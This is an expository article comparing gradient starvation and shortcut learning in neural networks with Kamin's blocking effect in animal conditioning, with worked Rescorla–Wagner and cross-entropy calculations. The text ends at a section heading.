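# Gradient starvation and feature suppression in neural networks compared with blocking in animal learning

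## What blocking is, and what would count as blocking in a neural network

Blocking is an effect in animal learning in which an animal that already expects an outcome from one cue learns little about a second cue that later appears alongside the first. The standard example comes from the psychologist Leon Kamin's experiments with rats in the 1960s. A rat hears a noise, a shock follows, and after enough repetitions the noise alone frightens it. The experimenter then adds a light to the noise, and the same shock follows. When the light later comes on alone, the rat shows little fear, even though a shock had followed the light every time before.

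Something that looks similar happens in image classifiers. Suppose a neural network is trained to tell waterbirds from landbirds, using pictures in which nearly all the waterbirds appear against water and nearly all the landbirds against land. The network may come to rely largely on the background and label a landbird in front of a lake as a waterbird. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) used a dataset of this kind in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. Every training picture contained a bird, and the bird predicted the label better than the background did, but the network too often followed the background when the two disagreed.

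In both cases, the learner has one good predictor and learns little about a second. The outcomes are similar, but it is harder to say whether the causes are too, and even stating that question properly requires some vocabulary from both fields.

### Cues, outcomes and prediction error

A cue is a signal, such as a noise or a light, and an outcome is an event that follows it and matters to the animal, such as food or a shock. Textbooks call these the conditioned stimulus and the unconditioned stimulus. Two cues presented together make a compound. Experimenters can't observe what a rat has learned directly, so they measure it through behaviour, for instance by how much a frightened rat slows down when pressing a lever for food.

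A blocking experiment has two phases and a test. In phase one, the outcome follows the blocking cue, A, alone. In phase two, it follows A together with a new cue, X, called the target cue. In the test, the experimenter presents X alone. In their review *Selectivity in associative learning*, Boddez, Haesen and colleagues (2014) list demonstrations of blocking in snails, honeybees, goldfish, rats and humans.

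Blocking is evidence against the old idea that an animal links two events simply because they occur close together. In phase two the light and the shock repeatedly occur together, yet the link between them stays weak. The best-known explanation is that learning needs a prediction error, the difference between the outcome that occurs and the outcome predicted from all the cues present. The noise already predicts the shock when the light is introduced, so the error is close to zero and the animal learns little about the light.

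On this account, blocking appears because all the cues present share a single error. If every cue had its own error, the light, which at first predicts nothing, would have a large one, and the rat would learn about it quickly. In *Attention as Conditioning*, Qiao (2025) compares learning rules from psychology with the memory updates inside some transformer networks and shows algebraically that rules with a shared error term produce blocking, while rules that only store co-occurrences do not.

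### Features, weights and the training signal

For a network, the counterpart of a cue is a feature, a property of the input that the network can use to predict the label. The label is the correct answer given with each training example, such as "waterbird". A core feature defines the label and still predicts it under new conditions; in this example, it is the bird itself. A shortcut feature, or spurious feature, predicts the label in the training data but not elsewhere. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a network that recognises cows on grass but fails on a cow at the beach. Ordinary testing does not reveal the problem, because test pictures usually come from the same collection as the training pictures and so also show cows on grass.

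The network is a stack of layers. Each layer computes numbers from the numbers in the layer before it, and adjustable weights set how strongly each number counts. The pattern of activity in the hidden layers, which lie between input and output, is the network's representation of the picture. The last layer computes a weighted sum of that representation, called the logit, a raw score that a fixed formula turns into a probability, such as 0.9 for "waterbird".

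During training, the loss measures how bad a network's answer is. Most classifiers use cross-entropy loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. The loss is 0.01 when that probability is 0.99, 0.69 when it is 0.5, and 4.6 when it is 0.01. The gradient measures, for each weight, how much the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. Gradient descent moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss and repeats this many thousands of times.

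Blocking depends on the size of those steps. With cross-entropy loss, the derivative of the loss with respect to the logit is p − y, where p is the predicted probability of "waterbird" and y is 1 for a waterbird and 0 for a landbird. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes this as the difference between the model's probability and what happened, which amounts to a prediction error. In a single-layer network, the gradient for the weight on a feature is that error multiplied by the feature's value.

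In a picture of a waterbird on water, let the bird and the background each have the value 1, and let both weights start at 0. The logit is 0, p is 0.5, and the error pushes each weight up with a strength of 0.5. If the background weight has grown to 5 while the bird weight is still near 0, the logit is about 5, p is 0.993, and the push has dropped to 0.007, roughly a seventy-fifth of what it was. Both weights get this same small push, even though the bird weight has barely moved, because the error depends on the total. This is called gradient starvation. In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki and colleagues (2020) developed a theory of it for networks that learn one feature faster than another because it is stronger.

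Learning about the bird slows down but doesn't stop, because p never quite reaches 1 and so the gradient never quite reaches zero. Exceptions in the data matter more. For a landbird in front of water, y is 0 but the background alone gives "waterbird" a probability of 0.993, so the error is almost 1 and the picture produces a large gradient for any feature that could correct the answer. Even a few such pictures preserve some of the training signal. Kamin's basic design had no such exceptions, since the shock followed every noise.

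### Blocking and overshadowing

Pavlov had already described overshadowing, in which two untrained cues appear together from the first trial. The animal learns less about a cue, especially the weaker one, than it would if that cue came alone. A shared error explains this too. Both cues start with no associative strength, and the louder or brighter one gains it faster. The error reaches zero once their combined strength matches the outcome, whereas in blocking it reaches zero before the target cue first appears.

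Because the two effects are so similar, overshadowing often serves as the control for blocking, as Boddez and colleagues explain. One group of rats gets the noise first and then the compound, and another group gets only the compound. If the first group fears the light less, the earlier noise training caused the difference. A comparison with rats that had the light alone would not separate blocking from overshadowing.

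Ordinary network training is set up like an overshadowing experiment, since bird and background are both in the data from the first step. But the network may learn the background so fast that it classifies most pictures correctly before it has learned much about the bird, and from then on the situation is much like phase two of a blocking experiment. It seems fair to say that the design is that of overshadowing but the time course resembles blocking. A strict counterpart of Kamin's design would train a network on one feature until the loss is low, then add the other feature, and compare the result with a network trained on both from the start.

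### Failing to learn and failing to show it

Boddez and colleagues describe the target cue's link with the outcome as "poorly learned or poorly expressed", deliberately allowing for two explanations. A rat that stays calm when the light comes on may never have linked light and shock, or it may have formed the link without acting on it. According to comparator theory, the rat has formed the link but responds weakly to the light because, at the test, it retrieves that link and compares it with the noise's stronger link to the shock. If so, weakening the noise's link with the shock afterwards should make the rat show fear of the light without further training on the light, and some experiments find this.

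Researchers can test what information a network's hidden layers carry. In last-layer retraining, they freeze all the earlier layers and replace the last one with a new layer, usually fitted to pictures in which the background no longer predicts the label. If the new layer classifies birds well, the hidden layers already carried the information about birds, and the old last layer gave it too little weight. Kirichenko and colleagues often found this.

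This network is not a clean match for a rat that has learned about the light but does not show it. The rat can presumably see the light, since Boddez and colleagues note that most blocking studies give no reason to expect a failure of perception. The doubt is about whether it has learned the link from light to shock. A feature in the network's hidden layers corresponds more closely to seeing the light, and the last-layer weight on that feature corresponds to the link. On this reading, a network that represents birds well but puts a small weight on that feature has failed to learn the link, as has the blocked rat if the prediction-error account is right. Finding the neglected feature inside a network therefore does not by itself count against starvation, since it may only show which layer was starved.

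### Three questions to put to each experiment

The same three questions apply to the animal experiments and the network experiments:

1. Did the animal or network learn one cue or feature first, and did the experimenter arrange that order or did it come from the feature's own speed?
2. Did the missing error cause the weak learning about the other cue or feature?
3. Is the neglected feature absent from the representation, or present and unused?

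Showing that low error caused the weak learning is probably the hardest part. The two occur together in almost any network that has finished training, and the neglected feature may simply be difficult to learn. A researcher can check this by training another network on that feature alone. If that network also does badly, there may be little for starvation to explain. A stronger check is to bring the error back by changing the outcome or the loss, without changing the features, and see whether learning resumes.

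Attention may also explain blocking in animals. The psychologist Nicholas Mackintosh proposed that animals attend less to a cue that predicts the outcome less well than the cues presented with it, and so learn less about it. Eye-tracking studies reviewed by Boddez and colleagues found that people spend less time looking at blocked cues. Both explanations could be correct, and Boddez and colleagues think blocking has no single cause.

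### Testing the target alone, or against the shortcut

Whether a cue or feature counts as blocked can depend on the test. A target-alone test presents the neglected cue or feature by itself, such as the light without the noise, or the bird on a plain grey background. A conflict test pairs it with a shortcut that predicts a different answer, such as a landbird on water. Researchers often report the results of conflict tests as worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group of examples where the model does worst.

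A network can classify a landbird correctly on a grey background and incorrectly on water. Suppose, for illustration, that the water adds 3 to the logit for "waterbird" and the landbird subtracts 2. On grey the logit is −2, so "landbird" gets a probability of 0.88. On water the logit is +1, so "waterbird" gets a probability of 0.73. The bird contributes the same amount in both pictures, but the water's contribution is larger. Adding the contributions is realistic, because Kirichenko and colleagues found that the logit for a whole picture was close to the sum of the logits for the bird alone and the background alone.

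Kamin tested his rats with the target cue alone, but worst-group accuracy usually comes from examples in which the cues conflict, such as landbirds over water. A network that does badly on those examples might still do well on the target-alone test that the rats failed.

The results of conflict tests also depend on how much of each cue the image contains. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018) combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, and found that image networks mostly classified the result by texture, while people classified it by shape. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) then found that the preference for texture rose with the amount of texture in the image. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, suppressed one cue at a time instead, and the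 networks' performance fell most when local shape was suppressed. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, objected that different suppression methods remove unequal amounts of useful information. When they equalized the loss, the networks again relied more on texture. They also point out that a network may still encode shape internally when its answer is based on texture.

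Target-alone tests are also flawed, because removing the shortcut usually leaves something else in its place. In one set of experiments, Kirichenko and colleagues used pictures with an easy digit, 0 or 1, in the top half and a harder image below. A 1 has fewer white pixels than a 0, so a black rectangle looks more like a 1, and the network may still answer from the top half after it is blacked out. They therefore also measured decoding accuracy, which is how well a simple classifier trained on the frozen representation can recover the neglected feature. Decoding accuracy needs a baseline, because even a network trained only on the digits, without the lower images, gave a representation from which a new last layer could classify those images better than chance. Only accuracy above that of the digit-only network is evidence that a network learned the feature in training.

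## Kamin's experiments with rats and the Rescorla–Wagner rule

Leon Kamin ran his blocking experiments at McMaster University in Canada. In a thesis written there, Theodor (1965) cites a 1964 report by Kamin of a "blocking effect". Kamin gave fuller accounts at two symposia in 1967. He reports in *"Attention-like" Processes in Classical Conditioning* that he had by then used more than 1,000 rats in over 100 groups.

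### Noise, light and shock

Frightened rats stop working for food, and the method relied on this. In *Predictability, Surprise, Attention, and Conditioning*, Kamin (1967) first taught hungry rats to press a bar for food pellets. Once they pressed steadily, he added four trials a day in which a three-minute cue ended with a half-second shock of 1 milliampere. The cue was an 80-decibel noise, a light in the otherwise dark box, or both together.

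He measured fear with a suppression ratio, which is the number of presses during the cue divided by the total number during the cue and the three minutes before it. A rat that presses 30 times before the cue and 30 times during it has a ratio of .50, which means the cue has no effect. If it presses 30 times before and 10 times during, the ratio is .25. A rat that does not press during the cue has a ratio of zero, so a low ratio means strong fear.

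At the end, each group met the light alone, without a shock. Kamin reported the first such trial, because every further light without a shock weakens the fear he was trying to measure. These were the median ratios in his basic experiment:

| Phase one | Phase two | Ratio to the light alone |
|---|---|---|
| Noise and shock, 16 trials | Noise, light and shock, 8 trials | .45 |
| None | Noise, light and shock, 8 trials | .05 |
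| Noise, light and shock, 8 trials | Noise and shock, 16 trials | .25 |
| Noise and shock, 24 trials | None | .44 |

Eight compound trials normally made the light very frightening, as the .05 shows. After 16 trials with the noise, the same eight trials left the rats pressing almost normally. Their ratio of .45 was about the same as the .44 of rats that had never seen the light before the test, so on this measure the compound trials had taught them nothing about it. (Kamin attributed the small drop below .50 to the mild disturbance that any new light causes.)

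The number of shocks or trials cannot explain why the blocked rats were less afraid of the light. The group that had its compound trials first received as many shocks, and as many trials of each type, as the blocked rats. These rats were more afraid of the light, even though they had last seen it four days earlier. Kamin's further controls showed that this delay explained why they were less afraid than the rats trained on the compound alone.

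Kamin then varied the design. Training the rats on the light first blocked learning about the noise, so the effect did not depend on one particular cue. Tripling the compound trials to 24 left the suppression ratio at .45. When the rats had only four initial trials with the noise, too few to make them fully afraid of it, blocking was partial and the ratio was .26. When he followed those four trials with 12 presentations of the noise without shock, the rats largely stopped fearing the noise and then learned about the light as usual during the compound trials. Blocking depended on whether the rats still expected the shock when the light was introduced. Presenting the noise without shock after the compound trials did not bring out any fear of the light, although later experiments on recovery complicate that result.

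### The light did not go unnoticed

Kamin's rats noticed the light on the first compound trial, when it was added to the noise. He had originally guessed that the noise would occupy their attention so fully that they would miss the light. In 153 rats that had already had 16 noise trials, the median suppression ratio rose from .02 on the last noise trial to .15 on the first compound trial. The change came before the shock on that trial, so it must have been a reaction to the light. Of these rats, 106 showed less suppression than on the trial before, 17 showed more and 30 showed no change.

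The blocked rats had also learned a little about the light during the compound phase. Kamin showed this with a more sensitive test, pairing the light with shock for four trials and measuring how quickly fear developed. Over those trials, previously blocked rats had a median suppression ratio of .28, against .38 for rats that had been exposed only to the noise. But a group given a single compound trial, followed by seven trials of noise alone, also scored .28, so the rats apparently learned what they did about the light on the first compound trial.

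Any theory of blocking has to account for a small amount of learning on the first compound trial and very little on the next seven.

### A stronger shock restores the learning

If blocking occurs because the rat already expects the shock, a shock stronger than it expects should prevent blocking. Kamin tested this by raising the shock from 1 to 4 milliamperes when he introduced the light. The stronger shock prevented blocking, an effect called unblocking. The suppression ratio to the light was .14, compared with .45 when the shock stayed at 1 milliampere.

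To test whether a stronger shock simply taught the rats more about everything, Kamin gave another group the 4-milliampere shock in both phases. Their ratio was .36, which did not differ significantly from that of the standard blocked group. The change in shock between phases, rather than strong shocks alone, had therefore restored learning about the light.

Only the outcome changed in this experiment, so it is close to the check that a test of starvation requires. Kamin concluded that an animal connects a shock with the cues before it only if the shock is surprising. He thought a surprising shock might make the rat search its memory of recent events. He admitted that the idea was partly circular, because he sometimes inferred surprise from the learning it was supposed to explain.

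### The Rescorla–Wagner rule

In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published a rule that replaced surprise with a number. After each trial, the associative strength of every cue that was present changes by

ΔV = αβ(λ − ΣV)

The symbols have the following meanings:

- V is the cue's associative strength, which starts at zero, and ΔV is the change in it on this trial.
- α is the salience of the cue. A loud noise has a higher α than a faint one.
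- β is a learning rate that depends on the outcome.
- λ is the greatest total strength the outcome can support. It is higher for a stronger shock and zero if no shock comes.
- ΣV is the sum of the strengths of all the cues present on the trial.

The term in brackets is the prediction error. For a single cue, the rule reduces to an older one by the psychologist Clark Hull. Calcagni (2016) solves Hull's rule exactly in *The geometry of learning*, giving a strength of λ[1 − (1 − αβ)ⁿ] after n trials with the outcome. Rescorla and Wagner changed Hull's rule by subtracting the total strength of all the cues instead of only the strength of the cue being updated.

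Suppose, for illustration, that in Kamin's experiment λ is 1 for the weak shock and αβ is 0.25 for both noise and light. On the first noise trial the error is 1, so the noise gains 0.25 in associative strength. On the second, the error is 0.75 and the noise gains 0.19, for a total of 0.44. After 16 trials the total is 0.990.

Now the light joins the noise. The error is 1 − 0.990 = 0.010, and noise and light each gain a quarter of that. In rats with no earlier training, the error on the same trial is 1 and each cue gains 0.25:

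| Compound trial | Error, noise trained first | Light afterwards | Error, compound only | Light afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0100 | 0.0025 | 1.000 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.0050 | 0.0038 | 0.500 | 0.375 |
| 3 | 0.0025 | 0.0044 | 0.250 | 0.438 |
| 8 | 0.0001 | 0.0050 | 0.008 | 0.498 |

The light's associative strength ends at 0.005 in the blocked rats and about 0.5 in the others. More training would add little in the blocked rats, because the light's total share of the remaining error is only 0.005. This agrees with Kamin's result after 24 compound trials. The rule also reproduces the partial block. Four noise trials bring the noise to 0.68, and the light then reaches 0.16. The rule does not specify how associative strength turns into bar presses, so only the order of these numbers can be compared with Kamin's ratios, and it matches.

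The compound-only group also shows overshadowing, since eight trials with the light alone would have brought it to 0.90.

Unblocking can be modelled by giving the stronger shock a λ of 2. When this shock is introduced, the noise still predicts only 0.990, so the error jumps to 1.010. The light gains 0.25 on that trial and reaches 0.50 after eight, about as much as it gained from the weak shock in rats with no earlier training. Earlier training with the noise still limits what the light gains, since the strong shock would otherwise have brought it to about 1.00. If the shock is strong in both phases, the noise reaches 1.80 during the eight noise trials Kamin gave that group before introducing the light. The remaining error is only 0.20, and the light ends at 0.10. The order again agrees with Kamin's results.

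The Rescorla–Wagner rule fits one of Kamin's results less well. When the noise is fully trained, the rule allows very little learning about the light on the first compound trial, but Kamin's sensitive test detected some. A defender of the rule can point out that adding the light made the rats less afraid on that trial, presumably because the compound differed slightly from the noise they knew. If they expected the shock less, the prediction error was larger and they could learn more. This explanation is reasonable, but the rule's equation doesn't include this effect of the light.

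### The same rule in engineering

Twelve years before Rescorla and Wagner, the engineers Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff published a rule for adjusting the weights of simple electronic learning devices, now called the Widrow–Hoff or delta rule. According to *A learning perspective on the emergence of abstractions* (Milin, Tucker and Divjak, 2020), Rescorla and Wagner's use of the total associative strength made their rule effectively identical to the delta rule.

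The delta rule is gradient descent on squared error, which takes two lines to show. Treat ΣV as the output of a single-layer network in which each cue that is present has the value 1 and its V is its weight. Let the loss be half the squared error:

E = ½(λ − ΣV)²

The derivative of E with respect to the V of any cue present is −(λ − ΣV). Gradient descent changes each weight by the negative of its derivative times a small step size, so ΔV is the step size times (λ − ΣV). With a step size of αβ, this is the Rescorla–Wagner rule. An absent cue has the value 0, so its derivative is zero and its weight does not change.

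If noise and light differ in salience (α), each weight has its own step size, which plain gradient descent does not allow. Gradient descent gives the same result, however, if all weights share the step size β and each cue enters the network with the value √α. The change in each weight is then proportional to √α, and multiplying it by the cue's value gives a change in the cue's contribution that is proportional to α. A salient cue therefore corresponds to a feature with larger values, and the rule predicts that it will be learned faster, as a strong feature is in gradient starvation.

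The match holds for a network with one layer. Rescorla and Wagner took the cues as given, but a deep network constructs its features during training, and those features may get stronger or weaker as training proceeds. The squared error in the Rescorla–Wagner rule also differs from the cross-entropy loss that most classifiers use.

### Attention instead of error

In Mackintosh's 1975 attentional theory, α stands for attention. It rises for a cue that predicts the outcome better than the other cues present and falls for a cue that predicts it worse. The original theory also had no summed error, so learning about the light depended on the gap between λ and the light's own strength. That gap is wide when the light first appears, so the rat could still learn a lot about the light from the shock. In this theory, the rat learns little because it finds that the noise is the better predictor and stops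 attending to the light.

This explains the timing in Kamin's sensitive test rather well. The rat has no reason to ignore the light until it has seen what follows it, so it should learn something on the first compound trial and little after that. This also explains unblocking, if a shock stronger than the noise predicted keeps the rat attending to the light.

A weaker outcome distinguishes the theories better than a stronger one. Suppose λ falls from 1 to 0.5 when the light is introduced. The error in the Rescorla–Wagner rule is then 0.5 − 0.99 = −0.49, and the light's strength drops to about −0.12 on the first trial. Under this rule, the rat should treat the light as a sign that things are better than expected and should not learn to fear it. But if any surprise preserves attention, a drop could restore ordinary learning. *Unblocking in a runway discrimination problem produced by a surprising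 reduction* lists the omission of an expected outcome among the changes that had produced unblocking in earlier conditioning experiments, which is hard to reconcile with the simple rule. The paper's own result, that removing a small reward attenuated blocking, is less decisive because the rats were learning to tell a better-rewarded cue from a worse-rewarded one. A negative error could help them do this by teaching them to expect less after the worse one.

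Kamin found that delivering an extra shock five seconds after the normal one on compound trials helped the rats learn about the light. The extra shock did not seem to act as a stronger shock, since rats that received it from the beginning of training learned no faster than others. Kamin recognized that it might have made the rats more alert on the following trials, in which case attention would explain at least part of the effect.

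In another of Kamin's experiments, blocking was stronger than either theory would suggest. After 16 trials of noise with shock, he gave rats 16 trials that alternated between noise plus light with a shock and noise alone without one. The light was now the only cue that distinguished shocked trials from unshocked ones. Under the Rescorla–Wagner rule, each unshocked trial should weaken the noise's association with shock, leaving some prediction error on the next compound trial to strengthen the light's. With the learning rates used above, the light's associative strength would reach about 0.5 after eight trials of each type. Mackintosh's theory also implies that attention should return to the light once it becomes the better predictor. Yet the rats showed no fear of the light when tested. Rats given the alternating training from the start learned the discrimination easily and had a suppression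 ratio of .13 to the light. Perhaps 16 trials were too few, or rats learn more slowly from unshocked trials than from shocked ones.

Fixman, Abati and colleagues (2026) used *PALMS*, a program that simulates several theories of conditioning, to test two models on the same blocking design. One was the Rescorla–Wagner rule, which is based on prediction error, and the other was an extended version of Mackintosh's theory, which is based on attention. The simulated animals had 12 trials in which cue A preceded a shock. They then had four trials with A and B together and four with two new cues, C and D, all followed by shock. If blocking occurs, B ends up more weakly associated with the shock than D. Both models produced this difference, which a rat experiment with the same design had also found, so the basic blocking effect isn't enough to choose between them.

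The two models gave different results when Fixman and colleagues doubled the salience of B and D. Under the Rescorla–Wagner rule, with the values they used, B's final strength rises from about 0.08 to 0.13 and D's from 0.19 to 0.34. A more salient target cue therefore gains more strength despite blocking, but B stays at about two-fifths of D's strength. In the extended Mackintosh model, B's strength hardly increased, and the blocking effect relative to D grew. Fixman and colleagues suggest that the simulated animals' increased attention to A offset the greater salience of B.

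Researchers could test that prediction in animals, but the test would not set attention against error, because the extended Mackintosh model includes the summed error that the original theory lacked. It would compare error alone with error combined with changing attention. Given Kamin's results with an extra shock and the effects of omitting outcomes, the combination looks more plausible than either mechanism alone. Standard gradient descent uses the error but has no separate rule that lowers a feature's learning rate when another feature predicts better. If blocking in animals depends partly on attention, a network trained by standard gradient descent can reproduce only part of the effect.

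### Supplying the error through dopamine

Changing the shock alters the animal's whole experience, so a more direct test keeps the outcome the same and supplies only the brain's error signal. Many dopamine neurons in the midbrain respond strongly to an unexpected reward and much less to one the animal has learned to expect, which is roughly how a prediction error should behave.

In 2013 Steinberg and colleagues ran a blocking experiment with rats. They trained the rats to expect sugar water after a sound, then added a light to the sound and gave the same sugar water. In some rats, they used laser pulses to activate dopamine neurons as the sugar water arrived in this second phase. When the light later came on alone, these rats went to look for sugar water more than rats that had received the same stimulation at other times.

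This experiment is strong evidence that a dopamine signal at the right moment is enough to produce learning that blocking would otherwise prevent, but weaker evidence that ordinary blocking happens because the signal is missing. Rats will also work for dopamine stimulation, so the pulses may have acted as extra reward, which would unblock learning as Kamin's stronger shock did. Even so, the intervention came at the time of the outcome, which makes it hard to explain blocking by attention to the cue alone.

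### Fifteen failures to find blocking

For decades, psychologists treated blocking as something every theory of learning had to explain. In *The Elusive Nature of the Blocking Effect*, Maes, Boddez and colleagues (2016) reported 15 experiments with rats and mice that failed to find it. The experiments used food or shock as the outcome and measured several kinds of response. Typically, one group learned that cue A predicted the outcome and another learned the same about cue B. Both groups then received A together with the target cue X and were tested on X alone. Maes and colleagues argued that blocking depends heavily on the details of the procedure and that nobody knows well enough which details matter, though they did not claim that it never happens.

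Fabian Soto objected in 2018 that learning theory does identify one of those details. Seraganian (2022) reviews the exchange in *Strawman argument characterises critique of Kamin blocking effect*. In ten of the experiments, animals perceived A and X through the same sense, for example as a tone and a clicker. An animal that has learned about a tone may respond to a clicker because both are sounds, and that response can hide blocking.

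A calculation with the Rescorla–Wagner rule shows how. Suppose that A, B and X each have one element of their own and share a common element, "sound", that all the elements are equally salient, and that λ is 1. Training A to the limit gives A's own element and the common element a strength of 0.5 each. Adding X then produces no error, so X's own element gains no strength, but X alone still has a strength of 0.5 from the common element. In animals trained on B first, X reaches 0.83 after the same compound training with A and X. Without the common element, the strength of X would have been 0 in the first group and 0.5 in the second. The rule still predicts some blocking when the cues are similar, but the gap is a third smaller and both groups now respond to X. If both groups respond near their maximum, the difference may be impossible to see.

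Soto's other objection concerned three experiments in which even the control animals barely responded to X. In the two that used shock, Seraganian estimates suppression ratios of .54 for the blocking groups and .50 and .56 for the controls. The controls had no fear of X, so there was no fear for earlier training to block.

Maes and colleagues had already repeated their analysis without the three experiments and still found no blocking. According to Seraganian, their reply to Soto, *Failures to replicate blocking are surprising and informative*, argued that there was no good reason to think that cues from the same sense make blocking harder to find, and cited evidence that rats generalise less from a clicker to a tone when one is familiar and the other new. Seraganian answers that the rats in that study still generalised a good deal. He also acknowledges that pigeons showed blocking with two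 visual cues in one experiment, so using a single sense doesn't always prevent it.

Soto's objections together cover 13 of the 15 experiments, all but the first and the fourth. In the first, both groups had ratios of about .02, meaning they were so afraid of X that a difference in learning would have been hard to detect. Seraganian suggests that X, a pulsing tone, was more noticeable than the lights trained before it. He also criticises averaging over several test trials, up to ten in some experiments, whereas Kamin had used only the first. Fear fades during a test without shocks, so the difference between the groups shrinks.

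These criticisms make the 15 failures much weaker evidence against blocking than their number suggests, but they do not fully answer Maes and colleagues. Seraganian concedes that versions of the same procedures had produced blocking before, and it is easier to find flaws in an experiment after it has failed. If similar cues and unequal salience matter as much as the critics say, the critics should be able to predict which designs will produce blocking. Schmidt and De Houwer (2019) note that researchers still do not always agree on what determines whether effects like blocking and overshadowing occur.

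Researchers have continued to find blocking. *Role Played by the Passage of Time in Reversal Learning* reports it in rats and replicates it within the same study. In people, the effect can be small. Participants in *Excessive teleological thinking is driven by aberrant associations* rated how likely cues were to cause an allergy, giving blocked cues an average of 0.55 and comparison cues 0.61. The difference was only 0.15 standard deviations, whereas blocking in Kamin's rats was nearly complete.

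Blocking therefore seems to be real but less dependable than textbooks suggest. Kamin found that either cue could block the other, but he thought this probably required cues that were about equally effective and did not generalise to each other. Features in a picture seldom meet those conditions, so a network that fails to show blocking with overlapping or very unequal features may resemble the animals in some of these experiments.

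## Training a network on one feature first, then on two

A one-layer network with two features, A and B, avoids the complications that similar or unequal cues cause in animals. Each feature has the value 1 when present and has its own weight, w_A or w_B, which corresponds to associative strength. Training follows Kamin's two phases, first with A alone and then with A and B together.

Qiao measures blocking in such a design with an index:

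blocking index = 1 − (strength of B after training on A) / (strength of B in a control)

The control network is trained on an unrelated cue, C, in phase one and then has the same phase two. The index is 1 for complete blocking and 0 for none. In a one-layer network, training on C leaves w_A and w_B at zero, so a network without phase one would be an equally good control.

### Squared error: the block never wears off

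Here α is the step size, which corresponds to the product αβ in the Rescorla–Wagner rule, and the outcome is 1. After p trials of phase one, the formula for a single cue gives w_A = 1 − (1 − α)ᵖ, which leaves an error of (1 − α)ᵖ.

In phase two both weights rise by α times the error, so the network's prediction rises by 2α times the error, and the error shrinks by the factor 1 − 2α on every trial. That factor is the same in the control. The only difference is the starting error, which is (1 − α)ᵖ in the pretrained network and 1 in the control. On every trial B therefore gains (1 − α)ᵖ times what it gains in the control, and the totals have the same ratio. This gives Qiao's formula:

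blocking index = 1 − (1 − α)ᵖ

With α = 0.2 and eight trials in phase one, the index is 1 − 0.8⁸, or 0.83. After eight trials of phase two, w_B is 0.08 in the pretrained network and 0.49 in the control. After 800 trials, the weights are 0.08 and 0.50, and the index is still 0.83 because it does not depend on the length of phase two.

The block is permanent because finite weights can minimise squared error. Any pair of weights that adds up to 1 predicts the outcome perfectly, including 0.92 for A and 0.08 for B, so the weights stop changing once the network reaches such a pair. Under a rule that only stores co-occurrences, B gains the same amount on each trial regardless of A's weight, so the index is exactly zero.

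The formula assumes that the compound is A plus B. Many networks rescale their activity to a fixed length, so adding B makes A's part of the signal smaller. Qiao also works out this case. With α = 0.3 and eight trials, training brings A's weight to 0.94, but A enters the rescaled compound at only 0.71 of its usual value. The network therefore predicts 0.67 instead of 0.94, the error rises to 0.33, and the index falls from 0.94 to 0.67. Something like this may have happened to Kamin's rats, whose fear dropped a little when the light first joined the noise.

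### Cross-entropy: the block fades, very slowly

Most classifiers use cross-entropy loss, which gives a different result in the same experiment. Each weight grows at a rate equal to 1 minus the probability the network assigns to the correct label. If the logit is u = w_A + w_B, that rate is 1/(1 + eᵘ), so u grows at the rate 2/(1 + eᵘ). Integrating shows that u + eᵘ grows by 2t over a training time t, where t is the number of steps times the step size. For example, 10,000 steps of size 0.1 give t = 1,000.

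Suppose phase one ends when A alone gives the correct label a probability of 99.9%, which requires w_A = 6.91. Then u + eᵘ starts phase two at about 1,006. By t = 1,000 it has reached 3,006, so u is 8.01. The logit has risen by 1.10, and B's weight gains half of that, 0.55. In the control, u + eᵘ goes from 1 to 2,001, u reaches 7.60, and B's weight reaches 3.80. On B alone, the pretrained network then gives the correct label a probability of 63%, and the control gives it 98%.

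| Time in phase two | w_B, A pretrained | w_B, control | Blocking index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 1.45 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 0.55 | 3.80 | 0.86 |
| 10,000 | 1.52 | 4.95 | 0.69 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.80 | 7.25 | 0.48 |

The index does fall, because the gradient never reaches zero, but it falls very slowly. For large t it is close to 6.91/ln(2t), so t would have to reach about 5 × 10²⁹ for the index to fall to 0.1, compared with about 1,000 for all of phase one. B therefore stays blocked in any training run that someone could finish.

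A general theorem implies that the index must eventually reach zero. In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved that if some set of weights can classify every training example perfectly, gradient descent on a one-layer classifier ends up with weights pointing in the maximum-margin direction. This is the direction of the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a logit of at least 1 in favour of its correct label. With A and B both equal to 1, that vector has w_A = w_B = ½, so the two features should end up with equal shares.

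The theorem holds from any starting point, including one where A has a large head start. With cross-entropy, no finite weights bring the loss to zero, so the weights grow without limit and any fixed head start becomes negligible in comparison. Soudry and colleagues also showed that this convergence is slow. The loss falls roughly as 1/t, but the distance from the maximum-margin direction typically falls only as 1/log t. The review *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) states the same limit for training in continuous time, which the calculation above uses.

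Despite that limit, A's weight stays exactly 6.91 ahead of B's however long phase two lasts, because the two weights always change at the same rate. Coding the labels and features as +1 and −1 leaves the learning unchanged and allows a conflict test, in which A points to one label and B to the other. In this test the logit favours A's label by 6.91 throughout phase two, so the network predicts that label with 99.9% confidence. A target-alone test that scores only whether answers are right would show no blocking, since any positive w_B gives the right label. The same network can therefore look completely blocked, half blocked or not blocked, depending on what the experimenter measures.

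The limit also removes only the effect of training order. If A has the value 3 and B the value 1, the maximum-margin weights are in the ratio 3 to 1 and the features' contributions to the logit are in the ratio 9 to 1, so a strong feature still overshadows a weak one even after infinite training.

Practical training departs from these assumptions in ways that could matter. Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step, would reduce A's lead. At a decay rate of 0.001, the lead would fall from 6.91 to about 2.5 by t = 1,000. Soudry and colleagues note that optimizers with adaptive step sizes, such as the widely used Adam, lead to a different limit. *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory* (2026) compares optimizers on tasks that set shortcuts against harder rules. It treats some of the networks' responses as common to the optimizers and others as dependent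 on the choice of optimizer.

### A blocking feature that is sometimes wrong

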